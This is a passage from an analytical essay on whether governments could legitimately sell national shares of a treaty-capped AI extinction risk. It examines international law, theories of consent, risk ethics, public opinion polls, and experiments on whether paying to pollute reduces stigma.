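The philosopher Leif Wenar defends a much more permissive view, though he is criticizing dictators who sell oil. In "Property Rights and the Resource Curse" (2008) and *Blood Oil* (2016), he argues that a country's natural resources belong to its people, so a ruler who sells them without the people's authority is selling stolen goods and the companies that buy from him are receiving stolen goods. Wenar relies partly on Article 1 of the two main United Nations human rights covenants, under which peoples may "freely dispose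 of their natural wealth and resources". For Wenar, a government can sell on the people's behalf only if citizens can safely learn about the sale, discuss it and stop it.

The treaty would allocate permits by population, so a people's claim to its permits looks at least as good as its claim to oil that happens to lie under its land, even though permits are not a natural resource. Many countries could meet Wenar's conditions. The government could publish the contract, newspapers could attack it, and parliament or the courts could block it. Norway sells its oil under similar scrutiny. Wenar's test therefore limits who may sell and how, but it does not forbid the sale. For him, the people's authority makes a sale valid, so he disagrees with anyone who thinks the sale is void even if the people want it.

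A treaty that adopted the test would also make the world somewhat safer. Suppose buyers wanted every permit, and countries with 30 percent of the world's people failed the test and had no AI industry of their own. Their permits would go unused, and the yearly risk would fall from 1 in 1,000 to 0.7 in 1,000. That would prevent about 2.5 million expected deaths a year, but people under the worst governments would lose any of the money that might have reached them.

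The condition that citizens can stop the sale needs to be stricter for AI than for oil. If citizens cancel an oil contract halfway through, the rest of the oil stays in the ground, but cancelling a sale of permits after the buyer has built a dangerous system may achieve nothing. Citizens would therefore need the chance to refuse before the buyer starts work.

A bigger gap is that Wenar asks only whether the owners could have stopped the sale. The foreigners it endangers own none of the seller's permits, so they have no say under his test. The article he relies on contains two limits that might help them. Peoples must respect international law when they dispose of their resources, and nobody may ever deprive a people of its own means of subsistence, as human extinction would do to every people. But the drafters were thinking about colonial exploitation, and the article doesn't address a very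 small chance of losing everything.

### The right to life

Under Article 6 of the 1966 International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, every human being has a right to life, and no state may take life arbitrarily. Governments may not suspend this right even in an emergency. The treaty binds the more than 170 states that have joined it, including the United States. China signed it in 1998 but has not ratified it.

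The Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, interpreted the treaty's right to life (Article 6) in General Comment 36 (2018). It said that states must protect people from reasonably foreseeable threats to life, including threats from private companies, and can breach this duty even if nobody dies. Courts give weight to the committee's interpretations, but these do not bind states as the treaty does. In 2019 the committee applied this interpretation to the case of Rubén Portillo Cáceres, a farmer in Paraguay who died after large farms sprayed pesticides near his home. It found that Paraguay had violated his right to life by failing to enforce controls on the spraying.

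A government that sold AI permits could hardly claim that the threat was unforeseeable, because the size of the risk would be written on the permit. It could reply that Article 6 does not require zero risk, since otherwise no state could license a power station. The question would then be what the government had done to reduce the danger and why it had accepted the rest. It would have a better answer if it could point to new clinics than if it could point only to a budget surplus. Nobody can say in advance whether a risk of 2 in 100,000 is too high, because Article 6 contains no numerical limit.

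Foreigners would have a weaker claim against the seller. States owe their duties under the treaty mainly to people within their territory and jurisdiction. The committee extends the duty to activities on a state's territory that have a direct and foreseeable effect on lives elsewhere, but the dangerous work would happen on the buyer's territory. Foreigners would have a better case against the buyer's government, unless the buyer was in China, which the treaty does not bind.

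### What a state's consent can excuse

The main rules on consent between states come from the Articles on State Responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. Although the Articles are not a treaty, international courts often cite them and regard many of them as statements of customary law, which binds states even if they have not signed a treaty.

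Under Article 20, one state's act does not wrong another state that validly consented to it, as long as the act stays within the limits of that consent. A government that sold permits would therefore find it hard to claim later that the permitted work had wronged it. It could still object if the buyer's government let a company exceed its permits. The seller's consent would not affect any complaint that other countries had against the buyer.

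A government's consent is invalid if the buyer has bribed its negotiators or another state has threatened it with force. Poverty does not normally count as coercion, so a country that sold because it could not pay its nurses would have consented under this body of law, even if Satz would call the market noxious.

Under Article 26, consent also cannot excuse the breach of a *peremptory norm*, a rule so basic that states may not agree to set it aside. A treaty that conflicts with such a norm is void under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. This is as close as international law comes to Locke's view. In 2022 the International Law Commission published a list of examples that includes the bans on aggression, genocide, slavery and torture. The list was not presented as complete, but it has no ban on environmental damage or on creating extinction risk.

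### The climate opinions of 2025

Two international courts have since issued advisory opinions on what states owe one another when their conduct threatens the whole world. Both opinions concern climate change, and Iglesias notes in *Indigenous Peoples and Climate Justice* that both courts recognize it as an existential threat. Advisory opinions do not bind states as a judgment binds the parties to a lawsuit, although the duties they describe may already be binding.

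The International Court of Justice, the main court of the United Nations, found in a July 2025 opinion that customary law requires states to take appropriate care to prevent significant harm to the climate system, a duty they owe to the international community as a whole. A state may breach this duty by granting licenses to explore for fossil fuels, even though private companies do the drilling. A critic of AI permits could apply the same reasoning to a government that licenses AI work. But the duty is only to take appropriate care, so a government could argue that a strict cap with independent assessors is what care requires. The court did not declare any peremptory norm against damaging the climate.

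In *Advisory Opinion AO-32/25* (2025), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights concluded that the ban on causing massive and irreversible damage to the environment is peremptory, and that all states must cooperate to end violations. Chile and Colombia had asked the court what human rights law requires in the climate emergency. The court reasoned that peremptory norms already protect some fundamental rights, and that nobody can enjoy those rights unless the planet stays habitable. If the law did not categorically forbid people to irreversibly destroy the planet's habitability, it would undermine the rights it protects most strictly.

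No international court had explicitly recognized such a norm before, according to Columbia Law School's *Jus Cogens and the Climate Crisis* (2025). A writer on Verfassungsblog (2026) calls the finding the opinion's "most legally audacious" in terms of legal sources. A majority of the judges supported it, and ICONnect's *When Climate Reached the Inter-American Court of Human Rights* notes that the court was not unanimous on some of its most ambitious points.

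The court's reasoning applies quite well to extinction caused by AI, since people must be alive to enjoy their rights. Its rule is a weaker fit because the court was protecting the ecosystems that people need to survive, and an engineered disease could kill everyone without damaging those ecosystems.

The ban is also unclear about small risks. The passage that Columbia Law School quotes covers human conduct that "may irreversibly affect" the balance of the common ecosystem, while the court's official summary refers to causing irreversible damage. If "may" includes a chance of 2 in 100,000, a similar norm for AI would rule out the risk cap and every permit, sold or not. If the norm covered only conduct that causes the damage, a sale would break it only once the catastrophe had happened.

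The court's procedural requirements would be easier to apply. It expects states to assess climate risks in depth, publish what they know and give citizens a meaningful part in decisions. Wenar asks nearly the same of a government that sells oil, but the court also wants states to find ways to take account of future generations. When damage crosses borders, the court treats the victims as under the jurisdiction of the state where the damage began, provided there is a causal link. If this rule were applied to AI, it would again help foreigners more against the buyer's government than against the seller's.

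The court considers that its standards apply to every member of the Organization of American States and expects national authorities to follow them. The United States is a member but has never ratified the American Convention on Human Rights, and China is outside the organization, so the opinion would have little influence over the most likely buyers. It could matter more to sellers, because a judge in Colombia or Chile who wanted to block a sale could cite it, though only by analogy.

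Neither these opinions nor the older rules deal with AI permits. Governments that agreed to national shares would presumably write the right to sell them into the treaty. An international court could then hold a sale void because of what the sale allowed only if it found a violation of a peremptory norm. A breach of Article 6 would not necessarily make the sale void. Citizens might win a ruling that their government had violated their right to life by selling, while the buyer kept its permits and continued the work.

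## Whether consent can be delegated and added up

Wenar would accept a sale that citizens were free to stop but did not. Failing to stop a sale is weaker than agreeing to it, though, and a buyer who wanted the agreement of 164 million people could not ask each of them. Someone would have to consent on their behalf, or the government would have to hold a vote and treat the result as the whole country's answer. Governments routinely do both, but it is not obvious that either amounts to consent.

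### What one person can permit

Consent lets a person permit something that would otherwise wrong her. When a patient signs a consent form, the surgeon may operate on her, and without her consent the same operation would be an assault. She gives up only her own claim, so she cannot authorize the surgeon to operate on the woman in the next bed, even if that woman needs the operation more. If life is an inalienable right, as Locke thought, there are also things she cannot permit anyone to do to her.

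According to *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, consent is valid only if the person can make her own decisions, gives it voluntarily and understands what she is authorizing. Medical researchers adopted strict rules about consent partly in response to Nazi experiments. The Nuremberg Code, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, calls the research subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential".

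A surgeon can operate only on the patients who agree, but an AI company cannot limit the risk of extinction to the people who accept it. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who asks a family whether he should jump an opening drawbridge to save five minutes, at a 1 percent risk of killing everyone in the car. One refusal ought to be enough to stop him. Häggström points out that the driver at least asked, whereas Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had asked few or none of the eight billion people who share the risk from AI. If Altman had asked them all, some would certainly have refused, and it is much harder to say whether one refusal should be decisive among so many people.

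### Consent on someone else's behalf

People can delegate consent, even to deadly risks. Before surgery, a woman may appoint her brother to decide for her if she is unconscious. If he then agrees to a dangerous second operation, he gives *proxy consent*, which has the same moral effect as her own. But she chose him, told him what she wanted and could have dismissed him the day before. A voter, by contrast, chooses among a few parties, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI, and has to wait years to dismiss the winner. People who voted for the losing side did not choose the winner.

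The philosopher Douglas MacLean looked for a kind of consent that does not require each person to appoint someone to act for them. In *Risk and Consent*, MacLean (1982) doubts that appeals to justice, rights or efficiency will do much to settle how safe is safe enough. He thinks the consent of the people affected is a more promising justification for centralized decisions about risk, but accepts that nobody can get actual consent from large numbers of people. He therefore describes three models of consent, each more controversial than the one before but able to justify more decisions. In *Consent and the Justification of Risk Analysis*, MacLean (1986) calls them models of "indirect consent" and asks how regulatory agencies could use it to justify their decisions.

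Arguments about risk commonly appeal to tacit consent, to consent inferred from people's choices, or to hypothetical consent. Applied to the AI sale, each of these models would justify more than the one before it, but would also be more open to objection.

*Tacit consent* is the consent people show by going along with something. MacLean (2006), in *Informed Consent and the Construction of Values*, suggests that it must be what justifies driving in a city, which endangers pedestrians, though he admits he does not know how the process works. A government could publish the contract for its permits and treat the lack of protest as agreement. But silence is weak evidence of consent when refusing achieves nothing. David Hume mocked the idea that a poor peasant consents to his government by not emigrating, comparing him to a man who was carried aboard a ship asleep and could leave only by jumping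 into the sea. A citizen who disliked the AI sale would be worse placed than the man on the ship, since she would face the same risk of extinction in any country she moved to.

A government could instead *infer consent from choices*, such as the wages for which people accept dangerous work. This covers people who have never heard of the sale but, as Hayenhjelm objects, it takes the decision away from them. An AI system might one day estimate from each citizen's messages what she would accept. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) argues against letting this replace a vote. Voters decide how to express their preferences, whereas the system would assign values to their words in ways that hardly anyone could interpret, and "one cannot commit to something one does not understand". The objection would be especially awkward here because the government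 would be using one opaque AI system to get permission for the risks of another.

*Hypothetical consent*, the agreement people would give under stated conditions, can justify the most. It can cover people who are asleep, absent or mistaken, as long as a reasonable person in their place would have agreed. *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (Enoch, 2017) describes an unconscious patient who needs a blood transfusion. The doctor may give it, apparently because the patient would have agreed if awake.

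Enoch sets out two objections to this reasoning. The first is that consent is a power, and a person who would have used it still has not used it. Similarly, a runner who would have won in better weather does not get the medal. The second is that the hypothetical agreement seems to add nothing to the justification. The patient would have agreed because she wants to live, and her wish to live is already reason enough to give her the blood. In the same way, if citizens would have agreed to sell their permits because the money would save 656,000 lives, a defender might as well appeal directly to those lives.

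Enoch defends part of the idea by separating two things people want from autonomy. They want their lives to fit their deepest commitments, and they want the final say over what happens to them. Hypothetical consent can help with the first but cannot provide the second. If a woman cares most about her children's health, a sale that pays for their vaccines may fit her values even though nobody asked her. The lack of a final say matters less for the unconscious patient, who could not have been asked, than for the country's 123 million adults, who could be.

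### What a parliament can give

Medical researchers face a smaller version of this problem in *cluster randomized trials*, which assign whole groups, such as villages or hospitals, to one treatment or another. If a trial adds a mineral to the water supply of half the villages in a district, the villagers cannot easily opt out. Under the Ottawa Statement of 2012, a set of ethical guidelines for these trials, a *gatekeeper* with the proper authority, such as a village head or a hospital director, may permit a trial in their group. Researchers must get that permission if the trial could substantially affect the group's interests. But the gatekeeper should not consent on the members' behalf, and the gatekeeper's permission does not replace the members' own consent where that is necessary.

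The guidelines let an ethics committee waive individual consent if the trial would otherwise be infeasible and poses no more than minimal risk. The AI sale easily meets the first condition. Whether it meets the second depends on what the risk is compared with. Under American research rules, a study's risks are compared with the dangers of daily life. Road accidents kill about 15 in every 100,000 people worldwide each year, so an added risk of 2 in 100,000 looks small. But the same rules require committees to consider the size of a harm as well as its likelihood, and an AI catastrophe, unlike a road accident, could kill everyone. An ethics committee is also supposed to have no stake in the trial, whereas the government would collect the money from the sale for which it waived its citizens' consent.

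A parliament is much more like the village head than like the unconscious woman's brother. Its laws bind people who voted against it because the procedure was fair, not because each of them agreed. A driver who opposed a new toll still has to pay it, though she never consented. A parliament that approved the sale could likewise make it lawful at home and stop the state from complaining later about work that stayed within the permits. But it could not give up a citizen's own complaint by consenting for her. If an AI disaster that fell short of extinction blinded her, she could still tell the buyer that she had never agreed to the risk, even though her country had. Parliament might pass a law that stopped her from suing, but it would be using its power over her rather than consenting on her behalf.

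A defender can reply that authority is enough. Legislatures set speed limits without getting each citizen's consent, and *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) finds that the United States has largely set safety thresholds for critical systems through broad deliberation among elected representatives, regulators and experts. This is a good reply for dangers inside one country. It gives up the claim that the citizens consented, but most laws don't depend on that claim. The quality of the procedure then matters more, because the procedure has to justify the risk in place of consent.

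Asveld (2006), in *Informed consent in the fields of medical and technological practice*, reaches a similar conclusion by comparing patients with people who live near new technology. She recommends a longer consent procedure for technology than for medicine, with less power for each individual to decide the outcome. Patients seldom question whether curing disease is worthwhile, so a doctor can go straight to the risks of a treatment, but people often question the purpose of a technology. In her example, opponents of 3G phone masts thought the existing masts were perfectly good for messages and dismissed the new ones as "games-antennas for addicted consumers". A consent form that described only the radiation would have left out what they most wanted to argue about. A parliamentary debate on the AI sale would also leave out the technology's purpose if it covered the risk and the price but not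 what the buyer intended to build.

### When everyone has a veto

Requiring each person's actual consent would avoid the problems of delegation but would make ordinary life impossible. Drivers put pedestrians at some risk, as people who cook with gas in a block of flats do their neighbors. If each exposed person could refuse, one refusal would stop the traffic. Philosophers call this the *paralysis problem*. The encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics* warns that a rule of actual consent would let a few people create "a society of stalemates". Häggström sees the same difficulty in applying informed consent to large engineering projects. A universal veto would halt technological progress, but anything less, as he quotes the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

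Voting theory has a mathematical version of this problem. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) studies how to get from individual to collective consent. It measures a group's veto power by the fraction of the options the group can rule out whatever everyone else wants. The economist Hervé Moulin showed in 1981 that if at least one option must always remain, a group of *s* voters out of *n* can veto at most *s*/*n* of the options. For example, if two voters could each rule out more than half of the options, together they could rule out all of them. Among 123 million adults, each person can safely veto less than a hundred-millionth of the options, which in practice is no veto at all.

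Larger groups can have useful vetoes. Under one rule that Dong and colleagues propose, a group making up a fraction *g* of the voters can block an option if all its members disapprove of it and rank more than a fraction 1 − *g* of the options above it. Suppose the government could retire its whole share, or sell a quarter, half, three quarters or all of it. Suppose also that 40 percent of voters oppose any sale and like larger sales less. To block an option, they must prefer more than 60 percent of the options to it. They prefer four of the five options, or 80 percent, to selling everything, so they can block that. They prefer exactly 60 percent of the options to selling three quarters, so they cannot block that, but a group of 41 percent with the same preferences could.

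This rule treats the minority better than a simple majority vote, under which the state might have sold everything. Dong and colleagues also want society to reject an option that some people disapprove of when everyone approves of another. For example, if a fund offered to buy the permits at the market price and retire them, every citizen might prefer its offer to a developer's. But even the best of these rules makes a decision fair without making it unanimous, so the 40 percent who wanted no sale could still find that their government had sold three quarters of the share.

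### Risks that may not need consent

Since nobody can live without endangering others a little, most philosophers try to identify which risks people may impose without asking. Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, gives each person a right not to be exposed to risks of relevant harm "without sufficient reasons". Whether a risk is permissible then depends largely on the reasons for imposing it, and philosophers disagree about what makes those reasons sufficient.

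The simplest proposal is a threshold below which a risk is too small to violate anyone's rights. Häggström would not object if the taxi driver's maneuver had a 1 in 10^30 chance of killing his family, because crossing the street is more dangerous. But *Risk Ethics* notes that nobody has found a credible way to derive the threshold, and that it seems wrong to set one without considering the benefits.

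A threshold is also easy to get around by splitting sales. If the limit were 1 in a million, the country in the worked example could not sell its whole share at once, because the share carries twenty times that risk. But it could sell the share in twenty batches, each at the limit. To prevent this, the limit would have to apply to all the permits together. Their total risk is the cap of 1 in 1,000, which is a thousand times the limit.

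Some philosophers would lower the threshold for worse harms. If a 1 in a million chance of killing one person is just acceptable, and the limit falls in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for killing 8.2 billion people is about 1 in 8 quadrillion. Hardly any AI research, and perhaps little else, could meet that limit. Depending on how they are set, thresholds would therefore allow every small batch or forbid the whole scheme, and in both cases the money would make no difference.

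Hansson starts from a presumption that everyone has a right not to be endangered by others, but argues that others may override this right if the danger is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Drivers, for example, put one another at risk, but each of them also gets to drive. This idea can serve as a compromise between two principles described in *Risk Ethics*. Under a *collectivist* principle, a risk is acceptable if it brings anyone a benefit that outweighs it, so one person could be sacrificed for the rest. Under an *individualist* principle, that benefit must go to the person at risk, so a few people could stop almost anything.

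Equal national shares seem suited to Hansson's test because under them each country and the rest of the world endanger each other equally, but the test also requires each to gain something that outweighs the danger. Two neighbors who each keep dynamite in the cellar endanger each other equally, yet both would be safer without it. A market in which every country sold its permits and paid its citizens might pass if the payments were large enough. One country's sale, considered alone, would fail because foreigners would bear 98 percent of the expected deaths and receive none of the money.

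Johann Frick asks whether each person could accept the gamble beforehand, for her own sake. This is a version of the *ex ante* view in contractualism. Fried (2015) explains in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* that one attraction of requiring unanimous hypothetical agreement is that it stops people from adding up burdens and benefits across individuals.

In Frick's main example, a virus will kill a million children unless doctors vaccinate them. One vaccine would save every child but leave each with a paralyzed leg. With the other, each child would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying and would otherwise be unharmed. Frick thinks the doctors may use the second vaccine, although about a thousand children will probably die, because the gamble is in each child's interest and no child has to suffer so that others can benefit.

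The child's risk of death equals the yearly risk cap, but she gets a great deal in return. If every country sold its permits for $100 per citizen, each person would get $100 a year for the same risk. Someone who would want $20 for a risk of 2 in 100,000 would, at the same rate, want $1,000 for this one. At the higher value of $3 million per statistical life, that person would want $3,000. Most people could therefore reject the gamble in their own interests, unless the AI work brought them something better than the money.

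AI research might save enough lives to offset the risk. About 8 in every 1,000 people in the world die each year, so research that cut the death rate by an eighth would save about as many lives in a year as the risk allowed under the cap would be expected to take. But Frick's test applies to each person separately. A healthy twenty-year-old in Japan has much less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying this year, so a medical breakthrough could not make up for the added danger within the year. For the benefits to outweigh her risk, she would have to count treatments that might save her life decades later. A seventy-year-old with heart disease could reasonably accept a gamble that she rejected.

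The test is clearer for a single sale. A citizen of the selling country might accept $100 for an added risk of 2 in 100,000, because that is five times what she would want, but unpaid foreigners could still reasonably refuse. Endörfer observes that contractualists usually mention compensation only in passing. Here it could decide whether refusal is reasonable, because only payment makes the risk attractive to people who do not benefit from the AI work.

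Frick adds a safeguard for gambles that take place in stages. Each step must be justifiable to each person when it happens, even if everyone would have accepted the whole plan at the start. Otherwise a government could hold a lottery to pick a few people for lethal medical experiments, on the grounds that, before the draw, the plan improves everyone's chances of survival. For AI, this would rule out a contract that let the buyer carry on after finding in tests that the system was far more dangerous than anyone had thought. A permit would have to lapse when the risk estimate it was based on changed.

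### The people who were not asked

A referendum comes closer to consent than a parliamentary vote because citizens vote on the sale themselves. Suppose the country in the worked example held one. Three quarters of its 164 million people are adults, 70 percent of the adults vote, and 60 percent of the voters approve the sale. Most politicians would call that result a clear mandate.

| Group | People | Part of the 8.2 billion exposed |
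|---|---|---|
| Voted yes | 52 million | 0.63% |
| Voted no | 34 million | 0.42% |
| Adults who did not vote | 37 million | 0.45% |
| Children | 41 million | 0.50% |
| People in other countries | 8,036 million | 98.00% |

Only 0.6 percent of the people the buyer was about to endanger would have voted yes. If every country held the same referendum with the same result, the figure would rise to 31.5 percent. For even half of humanity to vote yes, every country would need turnout of around 80 percent, with about 84 percent of voters in favor.

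Despite these figures, the 34 million people who voted no have a reason to accept the result, because they belong to the same political community as the winners, took part on equal terms and may win the next vote. Children will have votes later. None of this applies to foreigners. Munthe (1997) makes this point about a risk that Swedes and Danes had chosen to run. He regards their own exposure as their business, but objects that the citizens of the other countries around the Baltic had no choice about the extra risk they faced. Dong and colleagues assume that the legitimacy of collective consent depends on how well it respects the input of the people it affects. A risk of extinction affects everyone in the world, and a national electorate leaves out almost all of them.

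People have previously risked everyone's lives without asking them. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, three physicists on the Manhattan Project checked whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Häggström recounts that their report found this very unlikely but called further work "highly desirable", and the test went ahead. The people in charge were at least trying to win a war, and they did not sell anyone the right to take the risk.

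Future people pose a different problem, because nobody can ask them. Gunderson (2008), in *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, argues that it makes no sense to say they consent to what people do now. Their later approval would not count as consent either, just as a theft does not become a loan if the owner later decides she does not mind. Proxy consent works only for people who were once able to decide and whose wishes are known, so nobody can give it for the unborn.

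Gunderson thinks this counts against the objection as much as against the defense. If it makes no sense for future people to consent, it makes no sense to complain that they have not. Otherwise it would be wrong to cure an inherited disease in an embryo, since the person who will benefit has not agreed. Future people have not agreed to retiring permits either, although it might delay medicines they would want. He would instead ask what serves their interests and what leaves them able to act as moral agents. For the AI sale, this is a better question than whether they consented. Extinction would leave no moral agents, but if humanity survives, future people might be grateful for the treatments.

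### Whether agreeing to the cap was enough

The best reply to the referendum example is that foreigners were consulted through their governments when the world agreed on the cap. Each government accepted a certain amount of risk from others in exchange for an equal right per person. If the treaty also allowed trade, every government knew that a country without an AI industry might sell its right. On this view, a foreign government can't fairly complain about the sale, because it accepted rules that allowed it.

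But agreeing to a cap on risk does not mean agreeing to reach it. If a couple agree to spend at most $5,000 on a holiday and one of them books the most expensive hotel just to reach the limit, the other has reason to complain. A government might have accepted a cap of 1 in 1,000 because it expected the countries without AI companies to leave their permits unused. It would then have expected a risk of about 2 in 10,000, as in the earlier example without trade, and selling those permits would raise the risk almost fivefold.

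The strength of this answer depends on the treaty's wording. If the text allowed trade and the negotiators published estimates that assumed full use, a government that signed could hardly claim surprise. If the text allowed each country to "use" its share but did not mention sales, the complaint would be strong. A treaty could remove most of the doubt by stating the expected risk with and without trade, and by asking governments to approve each figure separately.

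Even a government that signed an explicit clause may have done so because the alternative was no cap and ten times the danger. Tenants who could only persuade their landlord to repair the worst of several faulty sockets have not agreed to be shocked by the others. A government that signs also gives only a gatekeeper's permission, and it gives none on behalf of countries outside the treaty. Prior agreement to the cap is therefore a good answer to objections from governments that signed with full information and a reasonable alternative, but a much weaker answer to objections from the people they govern.

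### What people have said about AI risk

No government has asked its citizens to approve a share of extinction risk. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable and there is "strong public buy-in". Scientists' agreement would therefore not be enough to lift the ban without public support. The statement does not define buy-in, so it is unclear whether a majority in one country would be enough.

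Häggström doubts that the medical idea of informed consent fits technologies that affect everyone, but he still thinks companies need democratic consent before going ahead. He thinks legitimate consent would require elections in which AI risk is at the center of the campaigns and voters know the subject well. When he wrote in August 2025, he saw neither such campaigns nor such well-informed voters.

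A more recent American poll suggests that AI is not yet central to election campaigns. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27 percent of 3,008 registered voters polled between 29 May and 3 June 2026 said AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. The "don't care" in the title goes too far. Someone can fear extinction and still put the rent and a sick parent first, particularly if she doubts that her vote would affect the risk, so a state selling its citizens' exposure could not take those voters' silence as acceptance.

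People can be concerned about AI in daily life without supporting a ban. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, an opinion article critical of the AI companies, claims that the public would probably end their enterprise if it could vote. It cites a 2026 Pew Research Center study in which half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life and 10 percent were more excited than concerned. For most industries, voters in The Argument's poll opposed a ban on automation. The exceptions were software engineering and manufacturing.

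To set a cap by consent, a government would need to know how much risk people would accept, not how much they expect. *Mitigating Societal Cognitive Overload in the Age of AI* (2025) says that AI forces societies to confront this question, and criticizes the Asilomar AI Principles, which experts drew up in 2017, for lacking broad public input. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the risk a person would accept their "Faust parameter" and puts his own at 2 percent, partly because he hopes AI will save humanity from other dangers. Häggström does not give his own figure but says it is far below the present risk, which he judges to be in double digits.

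The question would need to specify whether it means total risk or the risk from each new model, because otherwise an answer of "2 percent" would give the government almost no guidance. Under a cap of 1 in 1,000 a year, the total risk would reach Aaronson's 2 percent after about 20 years. If companies instead treated 2 percent as acceptable for each new model, as Häggström warns, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases.

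The cap would also depend on how many people had to agree, and a state could not work out that threshold from a survey of the risks people would accept. In a hypothetical survey, 30 percent of people would accept no added risk of extinction, 40 percent would accept up to 1 in 1,000 a year and 30 percent would accept up to 1 in 100. If half of the public had to agree, the highest acceptable cap would be 1 in 1,000, which 70 percent would accept. If three quarters had to agree, no cap above zero would pass.

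Better polls would not turn opinion into consent. A good sample of 3,008 people can show within about 2 percentage points what all voters think, but a voter does not waive a claim by resembling the people in the sample. If nine out of ten patients in a hospital would agree to a blood test, the nurse still has to ask each patient. Nor do respondents authorize anything for themselves by answering a poll. Marginal Revolution's *When are people OK with nuclear waste?* (2013) reports that some Swiss citizens told researchers they would accept a waste dump in their community. They had described their attitude without giving anyone permission to build the dump.

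A *deliberative poll* would improve on this by having a random group of citizens hear from experts and discuss the issue before answering. It could show what people would probably think if they understood the risk. Enoch allows that hypothetical consent can sometimes be evidence that an act is justified, even when it cannot replace real consent. If a well-informed group still refused the sale at every price, the government would have a strong reason not to sell. If the group accepted, the government would have a better case for the sale but would still have to put it to the voters.

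The state would also have to ask its citizens again. Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's political data, compares opinion on AI with opinion on abortion in the United States. Polls had shown that ending the constitutional right to abortion would be unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans. People who accept $100 for a danger they have never seen might change their minds after a smaller AI disaster, which is another reason not to sell permits for many years at once.

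## Whether paying for a harm makes people mind it less

Kelman and Sandel feared that once someone can buy the right to do harm, everyone minds the harm less. Researchers can test this claim. Some have asked people to judge companies that pay to pollute. Others have offered people money to live near something dangerous, or watched how people behave when they have to pay for their own misconduct. The results seem to conflict, largely because the researchers were studying different questions.

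### A pollutant called malzene

Hajin Kim describes the most direct test in *Does paying to pollute make pollution seem less bad*. In September and October 2023, the survey organization NORC collected 2,474 responses for her from a panel designed to represent the American population. Kim preregistered the study, putting her predictions on record before she had the data.

Participants read about malzene, an invented air pollutant that causes asthma and chest pain and harms plants. One group learned that no rules existed yet. The others learned that the government had limited each company's emissions, taxed every ton, or set a cap and auctioned tradable permits. Kim gave all three rules the same estimated benefits and costs so that none would look stricter than the others. To give the critics' claim its best chance, she stressed prices and markets in the texts about the tax and the permits,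 and she excluded from her main results people who failed questions about what they had read.

Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed that emitting malzene was morally bad, was shameful, and showed a company's bad character. Later they judged two invented companies. One emitted 10 tons and obeyed the rule, either by staying within its limit or by paying for every ton. The other emitted 13 tons and broke the rule.

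| Average score out of 100 | Limit on each company | Tax | Cap-and-trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stigma of malzene pollution | 62.9 | 67.2 | 64.0 |
| Harmfulness of malzene | 80.1 | 82.1 | 81.9 |
| Intention to act against it | 67.1 | 70.2 | 69.7 |
| Blame for a company that obeys | 43.6 | 57.1 | 58.2 |
| Blame for a company that breaks the rule | 69.6 | 75.6 | 75.9 |

Stigma was slightly higher under the tax and cap-and-trade than under the limit, whereas the critics' argument implies it should have been lower. Allowing for sampling error, cap-and-trade could have lowered stigma by at most about 2.4 points. The October 2024 version of *Does paying to pollute make pollution seem less bad* puts this bound at 4 percent, which is about the same, since 2.4 is roughly 4 percent of 62.9. The tax seemed to raise stigma by about 4 points, but that difference disappeared when Kim weighted the answers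 to match the population. The paper appeared in a journal in 2025, according to the University of Chicago Law School.

Participants judged the company that obeyed the rule much more harshly if it had paid. If a score of 50 or more counts as judging the company bad, 44 percent of participants condemned it under the limit, 58 percent under the tax and 65 percent under cap-and-trade. Kim had not planned to split the answers this way, and the split counts people who chose the exact midpoint as critics. But the average scores, which she had planned to compare, also differ by about 14 points. She argues that a limit makes everything below it look acceptable, whereas a tax or a permit charges for every ton. The participants did not accept Goodin's imagined excuse that a polluter who has paid may pollute.

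This result creates a different problem for pricing. Breaking the rule lowered public esteem for a company by 26 points when the rule was a limit, but by only about 18 under cap-and-trade. An AI company that had bought permits might likewise care less about staying within them if much of the public despised it anyway. The treaty would then have to rely more on inspections and fines than on the company's concern for its reputation.

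### Two reactions that may cancel out

About 82 percent of Kim's participants thought markets in pollution were wrong, whichever rule they had read about. Stigma may therefore have barely changed because people reacted to the price in opposite ways, rather than because they ignored it.

Kim found some evidence for this. Participants who read about the tax were more likely than those who read about the limit to think the government saw little wrong with malzene. People who thought so tended to condemn the pollution less, especially if they trusted the government. But participants also expected the tax to work less well and wanted the government to do more, and those who wanted more action tended to condemn the pollution more. Kim assigned the rules at random but could not assign these beliefs, so she cannot show that the beliefs caused the judgements. If they did, selling AI permits would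 reduce concern most in countries where people trust their government, and those are also the countries where a sale would otherwise look most legitimate.

Kim points out that she measured each person's opinion only once, just after they first heard of malzene, while the critics worry about what happens as people get used to a market. She suspects that both reactions would weaken over time, because people who saw that a tax worked would stop complaining that it was inadequate and stop taking it as a sign that the government did not care. This is plausible for air pollution, which people can measure, but a few quiet years under an AI cap could calm people without good reason.

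She also suggests that people may already have firm views about pollution, even from a chemical they have never heard of. Fewer people have firm views about selling a share of extinction risk, so the way a government presented the sale might influence public opinion more.

Earlier experiments had not settled the matter. Feldman and Perez (2009) found that Israeli participants felt less outrage at a polluter who had paid a tax than at one who had broken a limit or an agreement. As Kim notes, the first polluter had obeyed the law and the second had not, which alone could explain the difference. Ockenfels, Werner and Edenhofer (2020) called the same charge a price for some participants and a fine for others, and the label made no significant difference to how much they chose to emit.

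### Money for a waste dump

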